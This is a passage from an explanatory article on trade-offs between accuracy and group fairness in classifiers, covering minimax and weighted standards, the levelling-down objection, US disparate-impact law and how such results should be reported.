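The first threshold is for the group that starts with the higher true positive rate. π₁ is the share of all images that are positive and belong to that group, π₀ is the same share for the other group, and λ is the weight on unfairness. If π₁ is 0.3, π₀ is 0.1 and λ is 0.1, the thresholds are 0.60 and 0.33. Raising λ from zero gives the lowest possible error for each level of unfairness. If a penalised classifier has a much higher error than this minimum at the same level of unfairness, part of its error is avoidable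 in principle.

The estimate needs only group labels and each image's probability of being positive, but errors in those probabilities can distort it. The formula helps explain why equalising true positive rates can lower accuracy for both groups. If the probabilities are right, each group's accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.5, so moving both thresholds away from 0.5 cannot raise either group's accuracy.

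### Five standards and one case

Some trade-offs remain even after good training, and people disagree about which to accept. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) connect three common standards to older positions in ethics. The utilitarian standard minimises total error, the Rawlsian standard (after the philosopher John Rawls) minimises the error of the worst-off group, and the egalitarian standard minimises the difference in error between groups. Developers also use a rule that no group may end up worse off, and a weighted compromise.

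In an experiment by Zietlow and colleagues, targeted synthetic images raised accuracy on CelebA's lowest-accuracy group by 6.32 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.60 points. This result is a good test case for the trade-off. The gain did not come from a fairness penalty, but the same reasoning applies to gains that do.

| Standard | Its defenders' reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | An error is equally bad whoever suffers it | Reject |
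| Best worst group (minimax) | A system is only as good as its results for the group it serves worst | Accept |
| No group harmed | A doctor should not make one patient worse off to help another | Reject |
| Equal accuracy | Errors should not burden one group more than another | Accept, if the accuracy gap shrank |
| Weighted compromise | Everyone counts, but the worst-off count for more | Depends on the weight |

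The change fails the no-harm standard because average accuracy cannot fall unless at least one group loses accuracy. Tan and colleagues base this standard on the medical principles of doing good and avoiding harm, and their NH-Fair benchmark sorts methods by which groups they harm. The standard compares each group's results with those of an ordinary model, so it is easy to meet if that model performs poorly.

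For the compromise, let w be the extra weight on the worst group, so that each classifier's score is

(1 − w) × average accuracy + w × worst-group accuracy

The change raises this score if 6.32w is greater than 1.60(1 − w), so w must exceed 1.60/7.92, or about 0.20. In general, the break-even weight is the drop divided by the sum of the drop and the gain.

The effect of a weight of 0.20 on the other groups depends on how small the worst group is. The next table applies the same two figures to 10,000 test images.

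| Worst group's share of images | Errors avoided in the worst group | Extra errors in other groups | Extra errors per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 166 | 26 |
| 10% | 63 | 223 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 158 | 318 | 2.0 |

If the worst group has 1% of the images, accepting the change means treating one avoided error in that group as worth at least 26 errors elsewhere. Many people who would accept a weight of 0.20 might reject that ratio. The CelebA figures are averages over 32 attributes, and the smallest group could be as small as 0.3% of the images, so no single row describes the experiment.

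### When some errors cost more than others

These calculations count every error equally, but a missed tumour usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose the worst group has 10% of the images, the 63 avoided errors are missed tumours and the 223 extra errors are false alarms. Even someone who cares only about total harm should accept the change if a missed tumour is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

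The case is far weaker if the worst group instead avoids 63 false alarms while the other groups suffer 223 more missed tumours. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the harm to the other groups is about 35 times the benefit to the worst group.

Deciding how bad each kind of error is can also resolve the conflict over the blurred bird. If missing a waterbird is k times as bad as wrongly reporting one, the classifier should answer "waterbird" whenever the probability of a waterbird is above 1/(1 + k). The blurred bird has a 14% chance of being a waterbird, so "waterbird" is the better answer once k exceeds about 6.3. A developer should therefore decide how bad each kind of error is first, then look at the differences between groups that remain.

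### Minimax Pareto fairness

Minimax fairness alone can allow needless harm, because two classifiers may perform equally well on the worst group while one performs worse on every other group. Martinez and colleagues avoid this by choosing the Pareto-efficient classifier with the lowest loss on its worst group.

They also prove that a classifier with equal losses for all groups cannot have a lower loss than the minimax classifier for any group. Its shared loss is also its worst-group loss, which cannot be lower than the minimax value. A policymaker who insists on equality can therefore start from the minimax classifier and deliberately raise the losses of the better-off groups, which leaves no group worse off than training for equality directly.

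With two groups, the Pareto-efficient classifier with the smallest gap in error rates is also the minimax one, but with three groups it may not be. Suppose one efficient classifier has error rates of 10%, 25% and 30%, and another has 18%, 19% and 32%. The second has a smaller gap (14 points against 20) but a higher worst-group error.

To find the minimax classifier, Martinez and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the group losses. They then move some weight to the groups whose loss is at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss found so far, and train again. The finished classifier doesn't need group labels to make predictions.

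One study tested the method on notes from intensive care, using them to predict which patients would die. It formed eight groups from age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived, because the ordinary model did badly on patients who died.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
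| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax Pareto, then adjusted for equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Moving from ordinary training to equal sampling has a break-even weight of 0.17. Moving from equal sampling to the minimax classifier has a higher one, 0.36, because it gives up more average accuracy for each point the worst group gains. The final adjustment lowers the average by nearly four points and doesn't help the worst group, so it is preferable only under the equal-accuracy standard.

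The data are text, but the method also worsened average performance on HAM10000, a set of skin photographs in which the groups are the seven types of lesion. Performance was measured with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Compared with equal sampling, the minimax classifier improved the worst class from 0.64 to 0.56 but worsened the average from 0.41 to 0.49. Both scores changed by 0.08, so the break-even weight is 0.5, which is much harder to justify.

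### The levelling-down objection

If inequality is bad in itself, then a change that harms the better-off and helps nobody makes the world better in one respect, which most people find hard to believe. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, named this the levelling down objection, though the philosopher Temkin notes that opponents of egalitarianism had long used the argument. Under Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view can support a gain for the worst group that involves some loss to others, but under it a loss that helps no one is not good in any respect.

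Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell apply the objection to fair machine learning, arguing that the field levels down without the measurement, reporting or analysis that could justify it. They propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. If recall is 90% in one group and 70% in another, lowering the first to 70% satisfies an equality constraint but not a rule that every group must reach 80%. A minimum for recall needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms.

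Egalitarians reply that they also value welfare, so they can say that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall. Parfit (2012) rejects this defence because a moral theory must also be plausible about what makes an outcome better in any respect. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* answers that an outcome can be better in some respect without being better for anyone. Someone who thinks it bad for the wicked to flourish while the good suffer, for example, already accepts this.

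Even egalitarians who value both equality and well-being have to limit the weight they give to equality. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that, under one way of measuring inequality, the objection still keeps this weight to a minimum. A case with two groups illustrates this kind of limit. Suppose a classifier's score is its average accuracy minus κ times the accuracy gap, and the better-off group has a share p of the images. Lowering that group's accuracy by one point lowers the average by p points and the gap by one, so if κ is greater than p, the score rises even though neither group gains accuracy.

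A penalty on the absolute difference between two groups' losses has the same limit. When λ exceeds the share of the group with the lower loss, that group's weight in training becomes negative. A developer who rejects pure levelling down should therefore keep λ below that share.

A penalty that lowers accuracy for both groups is harder to defend. Liang and colleagues show that fairness can justify it only if the inputs are "group-skewed", meaning that even the classifier that is best for one group gives that group an error rate at least as high as the other's. This might happen if one group's scans are blurred. But if the classifier can tell the groups apart, every efficient choice gives the worse-off group its lowest possible error, even if equality is the only goal. Photographs of people often reveal the group, so a penalty that lowers accuracy for both men and women is usually a sign of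 poor training rather than a defensible trade-off. The result covers two groups and equal error rates, so it may not hold for equal true positive rates.

Another reply is that inequality is unjust when it comes from wrongful treatment, even if it is not bad in itself. If a hospital tested its scanner only on light-skinned patients, other patients can justly complain about how it treated them. But they are owed a scanner that works for them, and making the images worse for light-skinned patients would not provide one.

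### Legal limits

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice affects one group more harshly. Disparate-impact rules pressure organisations to narrow gaps between groups, but the federal government has withdrawn many of these rules.

On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that the ban on disparate treatment remains, and that data on unequal outcomes can still help prove intent. The Transportation Department's matching rule took effect on June 11, according to the Federal Register (2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title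 VI Regulations* reports that the health department followed on July 24 with a rule that took effect immediately. The health department's rule matters most for medical classifiers, since most US hospitals receive federal money.

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* notes that disparate impact is still a basis for employment claims under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, and that state and local laws impose their own obligations.

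Deliberately harming one group to match another also carries a legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not discard the results of a promotion exam because of racial differences in scores unless it had strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. Title VII also forbids using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, which would probably rule out per-group thresholds in hiring. A fairness penalty is less clearly a problem, because it uses group labels only in training and the finished classifier applies one rule to everyone.

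But equality law sometimes allows levelling down. In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Supreme Court found that Congress had unlawfully made it easier for unmarried mothers than for unmarried fathers to pass on citizenship. The Court ended the inequality by applying the stricter rule to mothers too. A practice can therefore be lawful and still open to the levelling-down objection.

### Alternatives to a penalty

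Zietlow and colleagues recommend collecting more images of the worst group, measuring again on held-out data, and repeating. This raises that group's accuracy without deliberately harming anyone, and it carries much less legal risk than a group-specific rule. It takes time and money, and it works only if the group's accuracy is low because it has too few examples.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires no retraining, but it does require knowing or guessing each image's group. Such thresholds made label sets more reliable for waterbirds on land. They can also make single-label predictions more accurate when the model's probabilities are wrong for one group, for example because training led the model to underestimate how common a disease is in that group.

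A classifier can also abstain and pass uncertain cases to a person. This can backfire when a shortcut makes the classifier confident in its mistakes. Suppose it is right on 60 of 100 waterbirds on land, and is confident in 30 of its correct answers and 30 of its 40 mistakes. If it answers only when confident, its accuracy on the group falls from 60% to 50%. Octadion and colleagues cite earlier work in which abstaining widened accuracy gaps between groups, but helped every group after group-robust training. Human review also takes time, and the worst group may wait longer for an answer.

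Zietlow and colleagues advise against deploying the model if the worst group's error rate is still too high. The decision should consider what would happen without the model. If doctors currently diagnose 60% of that group correctly and the classifier would reach 68%, withholding it harms the people that the decision was meant to protect. A developer could also deploy it only for groups in which it meets the minimum accuracy, but that denies the other groups any benefit.

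### What to report

To judge a trade-off, a reader needs the accuracy of every group before and after the penalty is added, the size of each group, and the results for every penalty strength the developer tried. If some types of error do more harm than others, the reader also needs the errors broken down by type. Average accuracy and a single fairness score are not enough. The invented results below are for three groups with 80%, 15% and 5% of the images.

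| λ | Average | Group A | Group B | Group C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 96% | 90% | 70% | 26 points |
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 96% | 91% | 75% | 21 points |
| 0.3 | 92.7% | 94% | 90% | 80% | 14 points |
| 1 | 89.0% | 90% | 86% | 82% | 8 points |
| 3 | 79.8% | 80% | 79% | 78% | 2 points |

Someone who wants the highest average accuracy, or who insists that no group lose accuracy, would choose λ = 0.1. The best choice is 0.3 under a compromise that gives the worst group a weight of 0.5, 1 under the minimax standard, and 3 if the goal is equal accuracy. If the developer published only the first and last rows, readers would see an eight-point gain for the worst group at λ = 3, but not that all three groups do better at λ = 1 than at λ = 3.

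The developer should choose λ on validation images, then report the whole curve on test images, with confidence intervals and several training runs for each value of λ. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier (2024)* develops statistical methods for such curves. Uncertainty matters most for the worst group, which usually has the fewest images. If the gain of 6.32 points came from a single group of 180 images, and the two models disagreed on a fifth of them, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −0.2 to 12.9 points. Even if the cost were exactly 1.60 points, the break-even weight would be 0.11 at the top of that interval, and no weight would justify the change at the bottom, where the gain is negative.
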